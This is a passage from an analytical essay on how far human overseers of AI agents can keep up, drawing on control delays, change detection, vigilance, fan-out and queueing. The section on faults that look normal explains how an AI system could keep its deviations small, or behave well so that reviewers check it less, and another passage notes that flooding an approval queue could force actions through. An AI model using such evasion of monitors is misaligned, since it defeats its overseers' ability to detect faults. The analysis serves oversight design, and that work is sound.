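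With typical delays of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, the formula gives a maximum controllable growth rate of 4 to 10 per second, or doubling times of 0.17 to 0.07 seconds. People should fail at somewhat lower growth rates, because the range of workable gains shrinks near the limit and their movements are never exact. In McRuer and Krendel's examples, the pilot controlled one unstable system with a growth rate of 2 per second at a delay of 0.07 seconds (g × d = only 0.14) and another with a growth rate of 1.5 per second at a delay of 0.20 seconds (g × d = 0.3). Both needed the pilot's continuous attention.

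Controlling an error that doubles every 0.17 seconds takes only about 5.8 bits per second, so a person with a delay of 0.25 seconds would lose control because of the delay before reaching the limit of their information rate. An error that grows faster needs an automatic controller between the person and the machine.

All these tests involved hands and moving objects. The formulas contain only the products g × d and K × d, so they take the same form whether delays last seconds or weeks. But a person who reviews reports may not behave like a proportional controller. A pilot pushes harder as an error grows, while a committee may do nothing for a month and then ban the whole activity.

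### When the supervised system reacts to the overseer

Regulators and content moderators act on old information too, and the people or programs they supervise respond to what they do. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, asks whether this delay alone can destabilise a population of agents. In the model, a share x of the agents behaves in a way that the institution calls radical. This brings each of them a net gain a, but also a punishment of size C with a probability p that depends on how large the radical share was Δ earlier:

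rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × [a − C × p(x at time t − Δ)]

The probability rises steeply around a threshold, with a steepness set by k. At one value of x, the expected punishment balances the gain. Near this balance, the equation becomes the crossover equation with K replaced by b = C × x(1 − x) × p′(x), where p′ is the slope of the punishment curve. The balance is therefore stable only if b × Δ < π/2, the same limit as for the pilot.

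In one of Itkin's cases, a is 2, C is 7, k is 10 and the threshold is 72%. The balance is then at 63% and the critical delay is 0.47 time units. Halving k makes enforcement come in more gradually and raises the critical delay to about 0.88. Itkin proves that the swings start small just past the critical delay and settle into a steady cycle rather than growing forever.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities, with 50 runs of 500 steps for each condition. Some agents had fixed habits and ignored the alarm. Others were reactive and turned radical whenever the delayed alarm was low. The rest used Q-learning, a basic method in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Itkin counted a run as a "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at any point in the second half of the run.

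| Delay (steps) | Fixed habits | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents' behavior changed abruptly as the delay grew. At a delay of two steps, 90% of their runs were stable, but at three steps, 62% ran away. Itkin concludes that reacting at once to old signals causes the damage, and that learning reduces it because the agents remember past punishments.

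The table supports the first claim better than the second. The agents with fixed habits never ran away, but those habits also meant that the institution had no influence on them, so their immunity is not a reason to prefer them. The learning agents could tell only 36 situations apart and couldn't plan. A more capable learner might work out the length of the delay and take advantage of it. The figures also depend on the definition of a runaway. With the cut-off at 30% instead of 40%, all the reactive runs at a delay of 20 count as runaways, and at 50% only 64% do. Even in the runs that Itkin labels as runaways, the average radical share in the second half never exceeded 30%.

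Sharper enforcement made runaways more common, as a higher loop gain would. At a delay of 15 steps, the learning agents ran away in 16% of runs with the most gradual response and 64% with the most abrupt. A regulator that also learned, but saw the same delayed information, reduced runaways from 32% to 20% of runs and raised milder oscillations from 32% to 40%. Itkin calls this suggestive, since 50 runs are too few to rule out chance. None of these results use data from a real institution. Itkin also cites earlier work on a class of models in which delay doesn't destabilise the balance, so the effect of delay depends on how the agents respond.

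### Delays and switches inside an AI agent

An AI agent that controls something brings its own delays into the loop. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* adds up the time that the agent spends on reasoning, calling tools, choosing a strategy, rearranging its workflow and revising its goals. It also counts two other things that can upset a loop, which are how fast the agent adjusts its own parameters and how often it switches strategy. All of them use up one shared "stability budget". In a simplified version, the loop is stable if

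γ > L × ρ + β × τ + ln ν / T

where γ is how fast errors would decay if the agent changed nothing, ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the total delay and T is the average time between switches. L and β convert adaptation and delay into lost decay, and ν is the largest factor by which one switch can increase a measure of the error.

In the paper's simulation, γ is 0.609 per second. For an agent with slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and a switch every four seconds, adaptation subtracts 0.120 from γ, delay 0.075 and switching 0.197. This leaves 0.217, and the agent's errors faded. For an agent with fast adaptation, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a switch every 0.4 seconds, the three amounts total 5.27, far more than γ, and the errors grew. Without adaptation or switching, the delay could be as long as 0.24 seconds before it used up γ. With the first agent's adaptation and switching, the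 limit falls to 0.12 seconds.

Switching can do harm even without any delay. The simulated agent alternated between two controllers that were each stable when used alone. By the formula, the agent had to stay with each controller for about 1.3 seconds on average to keep the loop stable, and the simulated loop became unstable at about that threshold. The paper proposes letting the agent switch only when the evidence favors the other controller by a set margin, which forces a minimum time between switches. An overseer who keeps rewriting an agent's instructions is also switching strategies, and may need a similar rule.

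The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that exceeds the budget may still be stable. According to the paper, estimating L and β for a language model may be difficult. The paper also treats human input as coming from outside the loop, so the sum of delays excludes the overseer's. If the agent depends on the overseer's answers to correct its errors, that delay should be included too, and would probably be larger than all the others combined.

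### Which limits survive adaptation?

In McRuer and Krendel's model, only the pilot adapts. The machine's characteristics stay constant, and the pilot has had long practice with it. If an AI agent learns, or its developer updates it every month, its overseer can't get long practice with a system that stays the same.

One result still holds, whatever kind of system produced the error. If the error grows at a rate of at least g throughout a delay of length d, it will be at least e^(g×d) times as large when the correction arrives. But g must now be the growth rate during that particular delay, so a measurement from last month may be out of date.

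The limits of π/2 and g × d < 1 apply only near a balance point and while K and g stay roughly constant for several delays. Even then, switching alone can make a loop within these limits unstable. The boundary may also be hard to see. In another of Itkin's sweeps, runaways among the learning agents rose gradually from 10% with no delay to 72% at a delay of 30 steps. An institution in that position would see fluctuations grow somewhat each year, without a clear point at which to act.

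The form of Bode's integral given above assumes a fixed linear loop, in which a disturbance at one frequency causes errors only at that frequency. In a system that changes its own behaviour, a disturbance at one frequency can also cause errors at others, so the integral doesn't apply in that form.

Prediction is affected most because the overseer's model has to describe the system as it will be when the correction arrives, and earlier corrections may have changed the system by then. A moderator who takes a week to deploy a spam filter has to forecast next week's spam from spammers who have already seen last week's filter. Move-and-wait has the same weakness if the system keeps running while the overseer waits.

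An agent that pauses after every step until it gets an answer puts its overseer in the same position as Ferrell's operators. The delay then makes the job longer instead of making control unstable. At ten minutes per answer, a thirty-step job takes at least five hours.

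## How soon can an overseer notice a fault?

When an agent pauses for an answer, the overseer knows when to look, but most faults come without a signal. The delay that can make a loop unstable starts when the fault occurs, so it includes the time someone takes to notice. The operator of the tank with the stuck controller had 49 minutes to shut it down. An operator who took 50 minutes to notice the error would lose the batch even if they then closed the valve immediately.

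### Looking often enough

In the 1960s John Senders used the sampling theorem of Nyquist and Shannon to work out how often a person must look at an instrument to keep track of it. A signal whose highest frequency is W cycles per second can be reconstructed from about 2W readings per second, but not from fewer. If a pointer swings back and forth at most once every five seconds (W = 0.2 hertz), the person must therefore look at it every 2.5 seconds.

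Looks take time, and a person can look at only one dial at once. If a look at dial i takes tᵢ seconds, including the eye movement, the overseer can keep up only if

Σ 2Wᵢ × tᵢ ≤ 1

With 0.4 seconds per look, the frequencies of all the dials can add up to at most 1.25 hertz.

*Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a randomly moving pointer crossed a limit. They glanced at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to the prediction. Five other students, who watched six dials, glanced at each one only 0.18 + 0.61W times per second.

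The frequencies added up to 1.2 hertz in both experiments, so the theory required 2.4 looks per second. According to the fitted lines, the first group made about 3.1 looks per second and the second about 1.8. The second group looked at the fastest dial half as often as the theory required, and at the slowest more than three times as often. Senders suggested that this group forgot where the slow pointers had been. They may also have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the required rate, but that doesn't explain why the two groups differed.

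Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students, an eye tracker and seven 90-second videos. Their students practised for 20 seconds, compared with at least ten hours for Senders's participants, but the two groups glanced at the dials at similar rates. Eisma's students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time, and 31% of the time for the slowest dial. They were also two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. So people look where something seems about to happen rather than following a fixed timetable.

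That can be a better strategy than a timetable, but it depends on noticing movement in peripheral vision. *Expectancy or Salience?* repeated the task with a viewing window that followed the person's gaze. Without peripheral vision, people did not distribute their attention effectively across the dials. Someone who supervises several AI agents through their logs is in much the same position, because an unopened log gives no visible cue when something goes wrong.

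The 2W rule applies to an overseer who has to follow the whole signal. If a warning lamp stays lit after a fault, the overseer only has to check it once per acceptable delay. For example, if a ten-minute delay is acceptable, one look every ten minutes is enough.

### Gathering enough evidence

Sometimes an overseer can't detect a fault from a single observation. For example, if an agent normally has to retry 10% of its actions and a faulty update raises that to 14.5%, no single retry shows that anything has changed.

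This problem, called quickest change detection, first came up in factory quality control. Shewhart plotted each measurement on a chart and raised an alarm when one fell outside set limits. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead, a procedure now called CuSum. The evidence from an observation is the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). For the agent, a retry counts as ln(0.145/0.10), or +0.37, and an action without a retry as ln(0.855/0.90), or −0.05. The detector keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

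Before the change the total keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of 0.01 per action. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible observation before and after the change. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.

A detector can always react faster if it may raise more false alarms, so a limit on delay has to include a limit on those. No detector is best for every possible moment of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) points out. (A rule that raises an alarm every day at noon has no delay at all for faults that start at noon.) Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore compared detectors by their average delay in the worst case. If false alarms may occur once per N observations on average, that delay is at least about

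ln N / D

A detector allowed one false alarm per N actions has to collect about ln N nats of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation supplies D nats. With one false alarm per 100,000 actions and 0.01 nats per action, the delay is 11.5/0.01, or about 1,150 actions. If the agent acts every ten seconds, that takes 3.2 hours, during which it makes about 50 extra retries.

This short formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee's fuller version adds a constant, which can be large and negative when each observation provides little evidence. For this agent the constant is roughly −550, so the best possible detector would need about 600 actions rather than the 1,150 the short formula gives. The short formula is more useful for showing how the delay depends on the false alarm rate and the evidence per action. Making false alarms ten times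 rarer adds only 230 actions to that estimate, while halving the evidence per action doubles it.

CuSum achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay, but it uses likelihood ratios, which people don't calculate in their heads. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation halfway through. The change isn't visible in the plot, but an algorithm detected it about 500 numbers later.

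A program with richer data can be much faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a language model starts making things up, using 33 measurements for each token, or word fragment. It estimates that these supply 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a delay of only 1.3 tokens. But the estimate assumes the 33 measurements are independent, and the true figure could be quite different if they aren't.

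### Reviewing one action in twenty

An overseer who reads one action in twenty, chosen at random, and keeps the same alarm threshold still needs 1,150 reviews, but these now span 23,000 actions, or nearly three days at ten seconds per action. False alarms also become twenty times rarer per action, so the overseer could lower the threshold, but that would remove only part of the added delay.

Varying the rate of observation works better than fixing it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a detector that keeps estimating the probability that a change has already happened. It skips observations while this probability is low and resumes once it rises. In their simulations, this cut the number of observations before the change by more than half and lengthened the detection delay by less than 10%. Skipping a fixed share of observations did considerably worse. The students who watched the dials also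 looked more often after a worrying reading.

### When almost every alarm is false

Overseers also misjudge what they read, though we have so far assumed that each review produces a correct reading. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates two properties of an overseer. Sensitivity, or d′, is how far apart good and bad cases appear to the overseer, in standard deviations. The criterion is how suspicious a case must look before the overseer flags it.

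Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and an overseer flags 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. Among 100,000 actions, the overseer flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged actions are bad. Most of the alerts that network security analysts have to investigate are also false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

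A stricter criterion makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the overseer misses more faults. If the overseer's impressions of good and bad cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, this overseer's d′ is 2.9. If they became strict enough that half of their alarms were real, they would catch only 31% of the bad actions.

Rare faults also limit how much a review can reveal. When one action in 1,000 is bad, the entropy of "good or bad" is 0.011 bits, so even perfect verdicts convey no more than that on average. The overseer who catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones conveys 0.0034 bits per review. At five minutes per review, that overseer needs about 24 hours to supply one bit.

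An overseer who makes mistakes also takes longer to detect a change. If the share of bad actions rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a perfect reviewer gets 0.014 nats of evidence per review. The imperfect reviewer goes from flagging 5.1% of actions to flagging only 5.9%, and gets 0.0006 nats per review.

Measured rates can be worse than the ones in this example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. About a quarter of the ratings concerned planted errors, and at that frequency about 59% of objections would be right. If one output in 1,000 were wrong, only 0.4% of objections would be right. The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

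*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verification can become more expensive as AI gets more accurate, because inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. More accurate AI can still let fewer errors through. If errors fall from ten per 1,000 to one, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50%, the number missed drops from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000. But the total can rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

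### After half an hour

These calculations treat the hit rate as constant, but it usually falls during a long watch. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double steps. *The vigilance decrement*, a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that he found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

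Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people become less sensitive to signals over time or stricter about reporting them. Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and asked them to report the slightly brighter ones. Sensitivity didn't fall, so the researchers concluded that people had adopted a stricter criterion. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a moving clock hand for brief pauses and found that sensitivity did fall.

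Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile these results in 1979. Listeners heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some listened for a tone hidden in noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms both fell in every condition, as they would if listeners had adopted a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and listeners had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But See and colleagues later found that sensitivity had dropped by the end of the watch in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions they collected, including slow tasks and tasks without a remembered standard.

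Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these declines could be artefacts. People raise almost no false alarms in an easy task, so when they become stricter, only their hits can fall, and their calculated sensitivity drops even if their true sensitivity hasn't changed. In Thomson and colleagues' experiment, people watched for names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which led to false alarms. When the analysis included only the targets and these other animal names, people's criterion still became stricter, but their sensitivity no longer declined.

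Klein and Feltmate don't accept that sensitivity never declines, and they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature. They also stress a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. A reanalysis of one large data set found evidence of such lapses where the original analysis had found evidence of lost sensitivity. Where sensitivity does fall, the loss may be small. In one of Klein and Feltmate's experiments, it fell from 0.905 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

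The best way to shorten the delay depends on its cause. A loss of sensitivity reduces the evidence from each review, so a clearer display or a slower pace might help. Lapses reduce the number of reviews, and an overseer who looks away a third of the time takes about 50% longer to detect a lasting change. A stricter criterion may be a sensible adjustment. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate cite, supports the idea that people at first expect too many targets and gradually match their responses to the true rate. An overseer who learns that only one action in 1,000 is bad has good reason to stop flagging doubtful ones, but will then miss more of the bad ones.

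It isn't clear how far these findings apply to office work. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* notes that laboratory sessions typically last 30 to 60 minutes and many of the tasks are boring and undemanding. Someone reviewing an agent's code has more to think about, but may work for eight hours.

### Faults that look normal

The bound on delay depends on how different the system looks after the fault. An attacker, or an AI system whose training rewarded it for passing review, can reduce that difference. For small changes, the evidence from each action shrinks with the square of the change, so a fault that does less harm per action can do more harm in total before it is detected. If the agent retries 12.25% of its actions instead of 14.5%, the excess over the normal rate is half as large, but the evidence per action falls from 0.01 to 0.0026 nats. The short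 formula then gives about 4,350 actions instead of 1,150, and the number of extra retries before detection rises from about 50 to about 100. Including the constant lowers both retry totals, but the second is still about 50% larger than the first.

Designers can prepare for a range of possible faults by building the detector for the hardest one to detect. This gives no useful guarantee if the range includes faults that look almost exactly like normal operation. Reviewing fewer actions after seeing reassuring ones is also risky, because a system could behave well for a while so that reviewers check it less. Choosing which actions to review at random avoids this problem as long as the system can't tell which ones someone will read.

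If the fault does not change what the overseer sees, D is zero, and the overseer can detect the fault only by checking another source, such as the bank's record of a payment the agent claims to have made.

Veeravalli and Banerjee also consider a detector that is given the probability of a change at each step but gets almost no information from its observations. Its best rule is to raise the alarm at a time fixed in advance, by which a change has probably happened. If a hidden fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting each day, then after 693 days it is more likely than not to have started. An overseer can apply the same rule by scheduling inspections in advance instead of waiting for a suspicious reading, provided the inspectors can examine something that isn't recorded in the log.

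## How many machines can one person supervise?

An overseer whose machine runs well for long stretches has time for a second one. Researchers who study robot control call the number of machines that one person can run at once "fan-out". Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

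Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it. If a drone can fly alone for 70 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to seven others while it flies. The fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, is therefore 8.

Olsen and Wood later had people assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, and Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task. Taranta and colleagues cite other work that puts the limit at eight to twelve robots. They also cite a finding by Cummings and colleagues that operators can supervise at most a few drones if the drones lack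 automatic route planning and obstacle avoidance. This fits the formula, because drones without those features have very short neglect times.

The formula assumes that the drones need attention strictly in turn. In practice two of them will sometimes need it at once, and one has to wait. Suppose that 70 and 10 seconds are only averages, that the individual times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution), and that a drone stops working until the operator has dealt with it:

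| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for attention | Drones working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7 s | 4.0 |
| 8 | 82% | 17 s | 5.7 |
| 12 | 97% | 43 s | 6.8 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 120 s | 7.0 |

The operator can restart at most one drone every ten seconds, and each then works for 70 seconds, so on average no more than seven can be working at once. Going from 12 drones to 20 therefore adds almost no working drones and makes the waits longer. Even with eight drones, the average wait is longer than the interaction. This may not matter if a waiting drone merely hovers, but if it has lost its GPS signal and is drifting towards a building, the safe number of drones is well below the fan-out.

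### Ten drones in a simulator

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated a fan-out and then tested pilots with drone counts below and above it. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed drones inspecting buildings in a miniature city. In trials with three other pilots, launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds of attention, flying one by hand took 38 seconds and changing a route took 51. Each drone needed a launch about every 526 seconds and each of the other two tasks about 0.4 times in a seven-minute session. On average, a drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for 24.81 seconds each time, which gives a fan-out of 263 / 24.81, or about 10.6.

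By these figures, each drone takes 9.4% of the pilot's time. Five drones require 47% of it, ten require 94% and fifteen require 141%. This share is called utilisation, and the fan-out is the number of machines at which it reaches 100%.

Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. Xu and colleagues paused the simulation three times per session to ask the pilots what was going on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots' awareness of the drones' condition averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Most of the drop came between five and ten drones, before the calculated limit. Their awareness of the inspection's overall progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70.

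Each drone covered 39.6 inspection points on average in a fleet of five, 38.2 in a fleet of ten and 32.1 in a fleet of fifteen. The whole site had only 532 points. If each point counted once, fifteen drones could have covered at most 35.5 each, so at least part of the decline came from a shortage of points rather than from overload.

The pilots coped with fifteen drones by doing less for each. One pilot said that with a small fleet he could improve the drones' routes, but with a large fleet his priority was to keep everyone safe. Route changes account for about half the attention in the fan-out calculation. Without them, fifteen drones would take up 69% of the pilot's time instead of 141%. Fan-out therefore depends on which interactions the operator can skip.

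The calculation includes a few seconds for the pilot to find out what has gone wrong, but no time for routine checks. If the pilot also glanced at each drone for two seconds every 30 seconds, the glances would take another 6.7% of the pilot's time per drone, and the fan-out would fall to 6.2. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and five to ten drones as the practical range. A simulator study with six pilots can't narrow that range much further, and real flights would add communication delays and poorer camera images.

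### How long can an AI agent be left alone?

If a coding agent works for 20 minutes and its overseer then needs five minutes to review the result, the fan-out is 5. If a better agent worked for two hours and the review still took five minutes, the fan-out would rise to 25. But two hours of work usually produces more to review, and if the review took half an hour, the fan-out would still be 5. Longer independent work raises the fan-out only if review time grows proportionally less than working time.

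An AI agent's neglect time is also hard to measure. An agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on confidently for hours, whereas a drone that has lost its GPS signal stops and raises an alarm. Measuring neglect time by how often an agent asks for help would give an agent that never asks an infinite fan-out. Neglect time is defined by performance, so someone has to find out when the agent's work starts to go wrong, whether or not the agent reports it.

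### One order for many machines

According to Taranta and colleagues, who work for the arms company Northrop Grumman, an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each robot needs its own commands. It grows faster if the robots have to coordinate, as when two vehicles push the corners of a box and the operator keeps switching between them to hold it straight. If the operator gives one order to the whole group, the effort barely depends on the number of robots.

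In the system that Taranta and colleagues describe, the operator gives an order such as "scan this area from above", and software divides the area and assigns vehicles. They report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles, in a US military field experiment in November 2021. The team also had a commander who planned the mission, an engineer who diagnosed faults in individual vehicles, and a field crew with its own officer. Taranta and colleagues divided the roles according to how much they found one person could handle without being overloaded. The ratio of 174 to 1 therefore leaves out much of the attention the vehicles needed.

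Becker and colleagues used an online game to study an extreme case of group control, in which a single command moves every robot in the same direction. Players steered up to 500 robots. They pushed an object through a maze fastest with about 130 robots. In another task, with 100 robots, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished sooner than players who saw every robot.

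Group control works when the machines can follow the same order and the overseer only cares about the group's result. But it makes individual faults harder to notice, because one robot that strays 100 metres shifts the average position of a hundred robots by only one metre. A company can give fifty AI agents one instruction, but someone may still have to review fifty different pieces of work.

### Cases that queue

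A fleet of twelve drones can never have more than twelve requests waiting, because a drone that has stopped to wait for an answer makes no new ones. An office has no such limit if its requests come from outside, or from agents that carry on with other work while they wait. Queueing theory describes such an office by its arrival rate λ, the average number of requests arriving per hour, and its service rate μ, the number the overseer could handle per hour of uninterrupted work. Utilisation is ρ = λ/μ.

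If cases arrive faster than the overseer can handle them, the backlog grows without limit. A reviewer who needs five minutes per case can handle 12 an hour. With 15 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by three cases an hour and reaches 24 by the end of an eight-hour day. If cases keep arriving at that rate, the backlog will shrink only if the reviewer handles more than 15 an hour.

Cases also wait when the reviewer has spare capacity. In the standard model, cases arrive independently at random and the time each one takes varies exponentially. The mean time from arrival to decision is then 1/(μ − λ) hours. For the reviewer who handles 12 an hour:

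| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait before review | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min | 10 min |
| 9 | 75% | 15 min | 20 min |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 min | 50 min |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 min | 100 min |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Arrivals rise from 6 to 10.8, which is less than double, but cases take five times as long because the reviewer can't save up idle time. If only three cases arrive in one hour, the reviewer is free for about 45 minutes but can't use that time on the fifteen cases that may arrive in the next.

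This wait is part of the delay in a feedback loop. If the alarm from the tank with the stuck controller joined the back of this queue at 90% utilisation, it would wait an average of 45 of the 49 minutes available to shut the tank down.

Letting machines decide whether to join the queue can shorten it. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) builds on Naor's rule that a customer joins only if the service is worth more than the wait. If help is worth an hour of a robot's working time and each request ahead takes five minutes, the robot should join behind at most twelve others. Raeissi and Farinelli simulated boats that monitor water and sometimes need an operator. A boat that continued without help had a 90% chance of failure if its battery was low and a 20% chance if it was about to lose its connection. Teams whose boats learned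 when to ask for help had up to 68% less idle time than teams whose boats always joined the queue.

The simulated boats always correctly identified the kind of problem they had, and a failure only took more of the operator's time. An AI agent has to estimate its own chance of failure, and one that overestimates its ability will not join the queue for the operator's help when it most needs it.

### A stable queue can be too slow

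*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a stricter test than stability. It describes a scheme that checks an AI agent's actions while the agent runs, blocking some outright and sending others to a person. For each kind of action sent to a person, the designer must state a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without added cost. The expected wait for an operator must fit inside that window. If nobody decides in time, the system refuses the action.

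In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more. The system holds the order for up to 10 minutes so that a manager can approve, change or reject it, and refuses it if the manager hasn't decided by then. Suppose the reviewer in the table handles these orders. At six orders an hour, the average wait is five minutes, so the arrangement passes. At nine an hour, the reviewer still has a quarter of the day free, but the average wait is 15 minutes, so the arrangement fails.

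Even when the average time meets the limit, many orders still go without a decision. If six orders arrive an hour, each takes ten minutes on average from arrival to decision, and in the standard model about 37% take longer than that. The real share would be somewhat lower, because refused orders leave the queue. To keep the wait under ten minutes for 95% of orders, the company could send this reviewer no more than about 2.8 orders an hour, which would keep the reviewer busy less than a quarter of the time.

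A larger team can work much closer to its limit. Besanson gives the formula for c operators who share one queue:

mean wait = P(wait) / (c × μ − λ)

where P(wait) is the probability that a new case finds everyone busy. One reviewer at 90% utilisation keeps cases waiting for 45 minutes, but ten reviewers who share a queue at 90% keep them waiting for only 3.3 minutes, because it is rare for all ten to be stuck on long cases at once. This requires that any of the ten can handle any case. If only one of them understands the database, cases about the database still have a queue of their own.

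When the wait is too long, Besanson suggests adding operators, blocking the action altogether or sending it to a person earlier. Sending it earlier gives each case more time, but a rule that catches actions earlier will usually catch more of them, which lengthens the queue. Besanson also argues that when a queue is saturated, teaching the agent to avoid forbidden actions can help more than hiring. This is true for the team of ten, where halving the requests cuts the wait from 3.3 minutes to about a second, while an eleventh reviewer cuts it only to 1.1 minutes. With a single reviewer, hiring helps more, because a second reviewer cuts the wait from 45 minutes to 1.3, while halving the requests cuts it only to 4.1.

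If the system automatically approved requests that nobody reviewed in time, an agent could get any action through by flooding the queue. Refusing them by default prevents this. But refusal, like a stop button, helps only when doing nothing is safe. If an agent asks to reopen a cooling valve, for example, a ten-minute wait followed by an automatic refusal can be dangerous.

### Faster work, longer waits

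An AI system that drafts answers or code can reduce the average time a person spends on each case. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that it can make cases wait longer at the same time. When cases arrive independently at random and the time S that each one takes can vary in any way, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

mean wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where E[S²] is the average of the squared times. The squares appear because a long case delays others in two ways. Compared with a 2-minute case, a 60-minute case is 30 times as likely to be in progress when a new case arrives, and the new case then has to wait 30 times as long, on average, for it to finish.

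Suppose four cases arrive per hour and a person spends exactly ten minutes on each. Utilisation is 67%, E[S²] is 100, and the mean wait is ten minutes. AI drafts then cut the time for 90% of cases to two minutes, but the other 10% take an hour because the draft contains an error. The average time per case falls to 7.8 minutes and utilisation to 52%, but E[S²] rises to 363.6 and the mean wait to about 25 minutes. A manager who measures only the time spent per case will report a 22% reduction, even though cases now wait about two and a half times as long.

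This reverses when the office gets busier. Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives equal waits with and without AI at about 5.5 cases an hour. At 5.8, cases wait 145 minutes without AI and 71 minutes with it, because a person working alone is then close to the limit of six an hour. At seven an hour, the queue is stable only if at least 65% of the cases go through AI.

Those figures have to include every repair. If customers find and fix the bad drafts themselves, the office's records will show two minutes per case and a short queue, because they leave out the customers' work. Bartolucci and Vivo also count the repair as part of the case's first review, but in many offices the case comes back days later as a new job. Treating repairs as separate jobs makes little difference here, lowering the wait from about 25 minutes to 24.

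The order of work matters more. If the reviewer can set aside a long repair whenever a new draft comes in, new drafts wait less than ten seconds on average, and the long cases take roughly ten minutes longer than before. This works well if the long cases are routine corrections, but badly if they are errors already doing damage, because the reviewer then always handles the most urgent work last.

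### When demand keeps growing

All these calculations assume a constant arrival rate. *Flow-by-Flow* considers a rate that keeps rising, as it might at a patent office where anyone can submit AI-written applications. The reviewers' load is the number of submissions V times the review time per submission L, and they can review properly only while V × L stays within their capacity C. If V grows by 20% a year and L by 8%, the load grows by about 30% a year.

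Capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year must eventually fall behind a load that grows by a fixed percentage. If the office starts with twice the capacity it needs, the load grows by 30% a year, and hiring adds 10% of the original capacity each year, the load overtakes capacity after 3.9 years. Even large improvements delay the overload surprisingly little. At 30% growth and with no further hiring, doubling the capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the load by 11.4 years.

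An office can prevent the overload by capping how much it admits for review. But the share it can admit is at most C/(V × L), which shrinks towards zero as the load outgrows capacity. With the same growth and hiring as before, an office that has just enough capacity to review everything today could admit 15% of its load after ten years and 1.6% after twenty. The cap protects the quality of the reviews that take place, but the remaining submissions must wait, be withdrawn or go ahead without review.

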